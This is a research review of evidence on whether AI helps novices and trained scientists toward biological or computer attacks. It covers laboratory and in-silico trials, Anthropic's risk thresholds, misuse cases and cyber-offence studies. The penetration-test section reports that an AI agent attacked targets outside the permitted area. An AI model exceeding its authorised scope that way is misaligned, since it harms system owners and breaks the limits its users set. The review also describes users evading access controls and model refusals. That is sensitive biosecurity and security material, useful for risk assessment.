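| Rented ransomware | A finished tool and a support service | A way into the victim's network | Yes |
| Hosted AI model | Advice, and labour on a computer | Materials, physical work and judgement | Yes |
| Open-weight AI model | The same, usually from a less capable model | The same, plus hardware | No |

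AI has most of the features on Cronin's list. It is cheap, simple to use and useful in many settings, and it combines well with other technologies, including drones. It has spread faster than she seems to have expected. Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the roundtable, writes that Cronin thought non-state groups were unlikely to gain access to full artificial intelligence, though they would use partly autonomous systems. Within three years of the book's publication, anyone with an internet connection could use a capable chatbot.

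AI suppliers also differ in how well they can monitor the use of their products. Nobel had no record of who used his dynamite in attacks. Spindel notes that drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer. A company that hosts an AI model can likewise watch for misuse and close accounts. But the developer of an open-weight model can't control copies that people have already downloaded, just as the Soviet Union couldn't control rifles it had already shipped.

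None of the earlier tools could answer questions. A bomber whose device failed had to work out why alone or find someone who knew. An AI model can respond to a description of the user's problem, much as the designers at Livermore did for the young physicists. It might have taught al-Qaeda some of what its operatives went to Hezbollah to learn. In Horowitz's terms, AI could lower the organisational barrier to a new method as well as the financial one. It would do less to help a group persuade members to take risks or keep them disciplined. Researchers still dispute how far written advice can replace the hands-on practice that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

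AI can also do some of the work of an attack. Firing ten rifles at once takes ten people, and even a ransomware affiliate had to spend hours inside each victim's network. One person can run many AI agents at once, so the number of attacks can depend less on the number of attackers. This advantage is greatest for work done entirely on a computer, since a group making a physical weapon would still have to obtain and handle the materials.

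A secret group has to choose between people it trusts and people with the necessary skills, and Aum mostly chose people it trusted. This trade-off harmed every covert programme Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. A capable AI model that complied with requests for both advice and labour could ease it by supplying skills the group's few loyal members lacked, as long as they could tell when its answers were wrong.

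## Does AI help beginners do dangerous biology?

A secret group without a biologist could ask an AI model for advice, but one of its members would still have to do the laboratory work. In tests, AI helped beginners a great deal with tasks at a computer, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, it made no clear difference to how many people finished.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. All took a four-hour course on using AI before learning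 which group they were in.

Both groups could use the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to stop dangerous requests, so the trial measured what AI could contribute if those filters failed.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also did a warm-up exercise in handling small volumes of liquid before the core tasks, and a separate measurement task. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

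Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five without it. The table combines these figures with the rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
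| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Every difference in the table could be due to chance, though the gap in growing cells was almost statistically significant. People with AI succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

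People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis and turned to it because so few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

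### What nine successes can show

When Active Site designed the trial, it assumed that about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Only nine people did, far fewer than it had planned for, and two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated the power for different increases in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If AI had doubled the odds, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the gain. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

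The observed completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting completion to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it by more than ten percentage points. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier assumed a ten-point gain for science graduates, from 1% to 11%. The trial makes an elevenfold increase very unlikely for the AI of mid-2025, at least on these tasks.

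The results also differ widely from what the simple chain of independent steps would predict. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 2% with AI and 1% without it, but the actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The gap is partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The rest is probably because the same capable people passed several tasks. A few unusually able beginners may therefore pose more of the risk than the average suggests, and the trial had too few successes (nine) to show whether AI helps such people most.

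The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so nobody had to buy equipment or get past the checks that companies make on DNA orders. The tasks were separate exercises, so participants never had to carry the product of one stage into the next. But the trial was also harder in that participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Since everyone worked alone, the trial did not test whether three or four beginners with AI could succeed by dividing the work.

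### Larger gains at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 beginners who did all their work on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between AI and ordinary internet resources. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

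Zhang and colleagues found that beginners' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds.

On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts who did not use AI. On a test about human pathogens, AI raised beginners' scores from 10% to 41%, while experts scored 31%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the results don't mean that AI made beginners better virologists than the experts.

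AI models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using AI. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, and beginners using AI scored 25%. If a task consists only of answering questions, a malicious beginner might do best to copy the model's answers, but copying doesn't help with physical tasks.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. People scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lost its advantage because every participant was given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for the information. The result is uncertain, since some models refused to help and the instructions accidentally left out a required section. If the explanation is right, the hard part would have been finding the facts, whereas in the Argentine experiment AI helped people who already had them.

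The study's small sample limits how far its results generalise. Ten people answered most of the question sets, and some participants had experience of testing language models, which a typical beginner would lack. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, although the researchers inferred this largely from what participants wrote about their work.

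Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar result for written plans. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus (95% range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. The institute tested selected instructions in a laboratory to check its scoring, but the 4.7 figure covers only how people did at writing instructions, not at carrying them out.

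Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also reports that, in the institute's internal studies, beginners who could consult an AI model managed difficult laboratory work. This is consistent with the Active Site result. Four of Active Site's beginners with AI and five without it succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, so a success with AI need not be due to AI.

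### What went wrong at the bench

One reason for the different results is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including everything needed for an answer. A beginner whose experiment has failed must first work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners also can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, a problem the Kenyan business owners had too.

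The participants' behaviour fits this account. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

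Participants may also have used AI poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could examine images of an experiment. METR, which worked with Active Site on the trial, warns that many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well. If so, the trial understated what more practised users could do. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so more use alone would probably not have been enough to improve their results.

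In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a closer analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and decide on a method. A computer could do all of this planning, so AI should have helped most with this step.

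Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group ended up with a plan that could have worked. Seventeen never requested any materials, and in their last attempts 27 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. The original analysis suggested that planning had gone well, because it counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were correct, and had then used the wrong ones.

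Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. So bad planning, often based on bad advice from the models, caused a good part of the failures that had looked like poor lab technique.

The 29 are a selected group, however. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab, and Rodriguez and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the others would have failed anyway. They therefore say only that the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%. They also classified people by their last attempt, which may raise the figure. Someone who began with a sound plan, failed in the lab and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.

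Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task and 17 failed. If the other 48 people with AI had also received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 32 of the 77 would have completed the task, compared with 14 of the 76 people without AI. If only 10% of those 48 had succeeded, the total would have been about 17, barely better than the group without AI. These are rough estimates, and we can't tell from the reanalysis which is closer to the truth.

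Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is reasonable for the planning step, but how much it would help beginners produce a finished virus depends on how hard the hands-on work is.

### How hard is the hands-on work?

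Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes gives tacit knowledge much of the credit for their failures. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, answer this view for SecureBio, some of whose researchers also worked on the computer study. They object that the term covers everything from using a pipette to an expert's intuition, which makes the barrier look larger than it is. They sort laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them:

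| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the foundational skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. They also say that training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

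The Active Site trial supports them on the easier skills. More than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells within eight weeks, though specialists had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. People without AI also did better than expected in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day exercise. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

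A gap that size in AI's favour would arise about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. After second attempts, the individual results add up to four successes with AI and two without, although the paper reports three without. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot can't show what people would have managed alone. During the pilot, an early version of the AI assistant kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists one other small laboratory trial, in which Anthropic tested eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

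Sceptics can reply that degree students and competition teams are a poor guide to what an isolated beginner can do, because students have teachers who correct their mistakes and no reason to hide their work. When Active Site gave people equipment but no teachers, 144 of 153 failed to complete the core tasks. Professional scientists use AI heavily but also seem to get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

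The two sides disagree most about which skills an attack requires. If foundational skills are enough, a patient beginner could acquire them in months, and AI could help by filling gaps in planning. If an attacker must also adapt procedures and diagnose failures that nobody has written about, they would need years of experience, a barrier that even Jia and colleagues accept is real. The former weapons scientists in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research described this harder kind of work. But they were building weapons to military standards, and her critics think a terrorist could settle for less. The Active Site trial can't resolve the disagreement, because it ended with a harmless virus and did not involve making or using a weapon.

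AI might also weaken the barrier unevenly. Some expert know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and a model trained on enough papers, forums and manuals may be able to reconstruct it. Muscle memory comes only from practice, but a model that checked photographs of each day's work for common failures could make that practice more productive by shortening the time between a mistake and its correction.

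### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median predictions for completing the core tasks with the actual results.

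| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents expected AI to more than double the completion rate. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they expected beginners to do well even without AI. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is rough, but it counts against the idea that the people who know laboratory work best are the most doubtful that outsiders could learn it.

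The institute also asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The question covered accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%. When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

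Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks. This result would raise the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

These answers imply that respondents saw beginners' laboratory skill as one of several sources of risk. The three medians lie close to a straight line, and extending it to the point where no beginner succeeds gives a risk of about 0.2% a year. By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the present risk comes from other sources, such as accidents, states and trained scientists. But an additional 0.4 percentage points a year is a large increase for an outbreak that would kill at least 100,000 people. If the respondents' estimate were right, such outbreaks would cause at least 400 additional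 expected deaths a year.

After learning the results, respondents predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Someone who knew that might reasonably predict a higher figure.

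### Trials with newer models

No one has yet published a laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's with 2026 models. New models come out faster than researchers can run such trials. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes repeating such trials every six months and using the results to check whether cheaper computer tests are a good guide to real ability. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little.

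Tests of newer models working alone are much quicker to run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's downloadable model, Beam, with 12 other open models on the human pathogen test that Zhang and colleagues also used. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, above the 31% needed to beat the median expert, and Beam scored highest. Models working alone averaged 41% in Zhang and colleagues' study, though possibly on different questions. But no beginners took part in Reflection's test, so it can't show how much the newer models would help them in the lab. The models of mid-2025 had also outscored experts on similar tests, but they made no clear difference to how many of Active Site's participants finished.

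## Does AI help trained scientists more than beginners in dangerous biology?

In Active Site's trial, AI made no clear difference to how many beginners finished, but the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps people who already know laboratory work. Some biosecurity writers think these people are the main concern because they start closer to success, ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

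If AI tripled everyone's odds of completing a project, a specialist with a 40% chance of success would gain 27 percentage points, while a beginner with a 0.1% chance would gain only 0.2. Trained people would also benefit first, so a developer that tightens its safeguards only after beginners succeed may act too late.

Beginners far outnumber trained scientists, but Righetti estimates that they would pose the greater risk only if AI helped them a great deal. In these estimates, biology PhDs remain the largest source of risk if AI gives science graduates a gain of one percentage point in the laboratory, but not if it gives them ten.

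Even experts lack some of the knowledge a dangerous project needs, because it spans several fields and nobody is expert in all of them. This weakens another reply, that experts already have most of what AI offers. Anthropic accepts part of that reply in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model. It assumes that experts can already find a credible route to catastrophic harm, so it judges the model mainly by how much it adds. Several of the specialists who tested the model found that it helped most where they knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

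### What trained biologists wrote with AI

In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and RAND ran a similar exercise in planning attacks. Neither of these early trials found a statistically clear benefit, although in OpenAI's study accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students.

Most of the later evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with reporting such a trial, though it left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

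For its Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level training to write a step-by-step laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Ten had the model with its safeguards removed, and eleven had only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. People with AI averaged 0.668 out of 1, 1.97 times the internet group's average of about 0.34.

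The scheme also counted critical failures, mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important warning sign. The ratio was just under 2 and the group with AI averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the result met neither threshold.

The score gives credit for a partly correct procedure, but a single critical failure makes the procedure useless, so a ratio of 1.97 doesn't mean that AI nearly doubled anyone's chance of success. The ratio also understates the progress between models. Biologists using the older Claude Opus 4 scored 0.498, 1.82 times their comparison group's score. The ratio rose only slightly with Opus 4.5, but the gap between the groups' scores grew from about 0.22 to 0.33. The later comparison group had four days instead of two, which probably raised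 its score and lowered the ratio.

Anthropic ran the trial again for Mythos Preview in 2026, with 12 biologists using that model and 6 using only the internet. Published readings of the card's chart put the average score with AI at about 0.64 but disagree about the internet group. One gives 0.37, while *Section 2*, a summary of the card, gives 0.27. The ratio was therefore about 1.7 or 2.4, and with only six people in the comparison group it would be uncertain either way. The card does give the critical failures in numbers:

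| | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Everyone had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days and the others over three. (The later card gives the Opus 4.5 group 5.6 failures, slightly fewer than the original 5.8.)

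No participant wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt using Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. As a rough estimate, if people were equally likely to fail at each of the 18 points and the failures were independent, an average of 4.3 failures would leave less than a 1% chance of a procedure with none. At Anthropic's warning level for this trial, 1.8 failures, the chance would be about 15%. A steady fall in mistakes could therefore produce a sudden rise in usable procedures. According to the card, carrying one out would still be hard, even for experts.

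The model made about as few critical failures alone as it did with a biologist. This counts against the claim that trained people get the most out of AI, at least for written work. Zhang and colleagues had found that beginners often did worse on such work than the model alone. But the biologists in Anthropic's trial had no background in weapons or biodefence, so they may not have known enough about this problem to improve on the model's answers.

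### How much expertise makes a difference?

People with relevant expertise did seem to get further. In a second Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with the model. Outside graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. Specialists in virology and biodefence who worked with the same model could usually produce plans they judged largely feasible. The card calls the model "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". But neither exercise had a group without AI, and the specialists might have produced feasible plans anyway.

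Anthropic reported a similar pattern in chemistry in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and the company concluded that users with more scientific expertise got more capable help from it.

An exercise with a beneficial aim gave the opposite result. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days for the same work.

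Six teams are too few to show that generalists with AI are better. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

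Even a tie would be important if specialists normally have a clear lead, but neither exercise tested whether they do, because every team had AI. The results suggest that AI narrows the gap between a specialist and a scientist from a neighbouring field. They don't show that it does the same for someone with no scientific training, who would not know how to frame the questions. When Anthropic's in-house scientists tried to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1, they had to rely on their subject knowledge to get useful answers, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

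### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns experts and new weapons.

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 during 2026. The Mythos Preview card defined it as significant help to actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this definition already covered many models, since they make such teams more productive. By June, the test was whether a model could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that only makes experts faster does not meet that test, even if it makes an attack more likely to succeed.

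Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also said the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from such weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model, and restricted access to the model's advanced biology capabilities.

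Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It did the same with Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, and judged both to be below CB-2. It treats models as CB-1 partly out of caution, because it can't say with confidence whether they pass that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the card for a life sciences model, reports that the model met the company's High threshold for biology and chemistry but not the Critical one.

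These judgements come from only a few people. For example, three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, meaning it was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. But it objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its conclusions on biology and chemistry.

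The thresholds also leave a gap for small groups. CB-1 covers people with basic training, and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams. A poorly funded group with one good scientist does not clearly fit either.

### The scientists Anthropic banned

Evidence of actual use also points to trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and most involved state institutions or state-supported research.

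In the first, an online platform resold AI access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Some had links to military institutes, and one sought help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. In the second, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on bird flu. In the third, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. In the other two, researchers on state-supported programmes studied venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

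Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The research could have served medicine or public health, and the company did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that nobody can determine from the cases whether the work was linked to a weapons programme. A military affiliation proves little, because armed forces also study diseases that threaten their own troops. The users hid their location or identity, which could mean that the work was secret or just that they wanted the best tools.

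The company banned the accounts it linked to the cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator returned within days.

AI's contribution varied between the cases. Anthropic's filters had blocked the bird flu researcher's requests to its stronger models, and the company judged that its weaker models gave mainly clerical help. But a safeguard designed for beginners can leave trained users largely unrestricted. The toxin researchers met little resistance because Anthropic had designed its biology filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from exploring new compounds.

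The list includes no untrained loners, but this is weak evidence that none have tried, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new and can see only what happens on its own service. The cases show that some scientists doing risky research want AI enough to evade controls to get it. But these scientists already had laboratories and institutional support, so we can learn little from them about small groups that have neither.

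### The missing laboratory trial

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparing trained scientists with and without AI. In all the trials with biologists and chemists, the end product was a document. Anthropic says it could not test whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, but it is supporting longer studies of how much laboratory skill matters.

A laboratory trial with trained scientists would be harder to design than one with beginners, because scientists differ so much in experience. Each scientist could do two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. The researchers would then compare each person's two results instead of comparing a new postdoctoral researcher with someone who has run a laboratory for 20 years. The written trials could be understating AI's value to experts if it helps them recover from failed experiments,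 or overstating it if most of their time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up.

### A small group with one trained member

The closest test of such a group is in the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, a person with operational expertise and a skilled AI user, and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high uplift at most stages. But experts found at least one critical gap in every plan, and because there was no comparison group, we can't tell how much worse the teams would have done without AI.

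A trained member could still make AI much more useful to a small group. That person could do or supervise the hands-on work that most of Active Site's beginners failed at, catch some of the model's mistakes, and use the model to cover neighbouring fields. The group might then need to recruit one scientist instead of several, which would also make the plan easier to keep secret. But the experts who tested Anthropic's models found that the models tended to develop a user's flawed idea instead of challenging it. A lone scientist is least likely to notice such a flaw in the fields where they rely on the AI.

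The number of such groups depends partly on how much training that one member needs. Righetti estimates that about one person with a biology PhD would try to make a virus every 22 years, compared with one science or engineering graduate about every 20 months. The risk would rise sharply if AI let a graduate fill the PhD's role. Neither Anthropic's trials, which recruited people with PhDs, nor Active Site's, which recruited beginners, tested whether it can.

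## Does AI help unskilled people attack computer systems in controlled trials?

A computer attack requires no laboratory or manual skill, so AI could in principle help a beginner with every step. In a randomised trial with chatbots from 2025, AI made no clear difference to how many people completed an attack. A few months after the trial ended, AI agents completed the same exercises with almost no help.

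### The RAND trial

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND sorted them into skill tiers, from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had no AI, and the other half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

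Participants attempted three attack chains, each made up of a series of questions about a practice system. The table shows what difference AI made.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody did, with or without AI | Almost nobody did, with or without AI |

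Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. An 18-point gain can be very uncertain in a trial this small. In a hypothetical example, if 48% of 40 novices with AI finished and 30% of 40 novices without it did, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 39.

Comparing the two tiers is even less reliable, because it subtracts one uncertain estimate from another. If the technical groups were about the same size, the 13-point difference between the tiers would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues say the larger gains for novices may reflect the skill levelling that economists found in ordinary work, but they call the evidence limited.

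The difficulty of the chains also made it harder to tell which group AI helps more. Results from a chain that almost nobody completes can't show this, and on the easiest chain, technical participants may have had less room to improve if many of them could finish without help.

The speed figures have another weakness, because they cover only people who finished. Although access to AI was assigned at random, the people who finished with it may differ from those who finished without it. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, the figures would understate how much time it saves any one person.

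In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. Active Site's biology trial used models without their safety filters, but RAND's results include the effect of refusals, so a criminal whose model never refused might gain more than RAND's participants did.

### Getting started and carrying out the attack

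AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the task.

AI can increase the number of successful attacks even if it only helps people get started. Suppose 1,000 novices try an attack, 20% get past the first step, and a tenth of those finish, for 20 successes. If AI gets 50% past the first step and a tenth of those still finish, there are 50 successes. In a trial with 40 people in each group, about one person would finish on average without AI and two with it, so the trial would almost certainly fail to detect this increase.

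The example probably overstates the increase, because people who need AI to get past the first step are likely to be weaker at the later ones. If only 2% of the 300 additional starters finished, the total would rise from 20 to 26 instead of 50.

But real attackers also have options that participants in a trial lack. Someone who makes a start, rather than giving up in the first hour, can spend months learning, look for an easier target, or buy the part they are missing from another criminal. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

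The trial could not measure how many more people would attempt a crime if they had AI. Its participants had already agreed to take part, and they did not risk prison by doing so. AI may have kept them working on a puzzle without making them more willing to attack a real company.

### Experienced testers with an agent

AI made a much larger difference in a study of people who already knew how to attack computer systems. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired them, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent that combined Anthropic's Claude Code software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose this model partly because it seldom refused authorised testing. Everyone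 had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network. The agent also attempted the task once by itself.

| | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses demonstrated | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 65% | 15% | No |
| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 75% | 10% | Yes |

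The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. A gap as large as the one in reaching the internal network would rarely occur by chance. But the highest score went to someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can get further than either can alone. Participants intervened 1,131 times, and nearly half the time they told the agent what to do next. The agent working alone found more weaknesses than the average person using it, but did not get beyond the outer part of the network. This is weak evidence of what the agent could do, because it comes from a single run, and an agent with a 50% chance of getting inside would fail half the time.

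People with the agent also made 505 attempts to attack targets outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by people without it. This drawback matters much more to lawful testers, who could lose a client over it, than to criminals, who don't have permission to attack anything in the first place.

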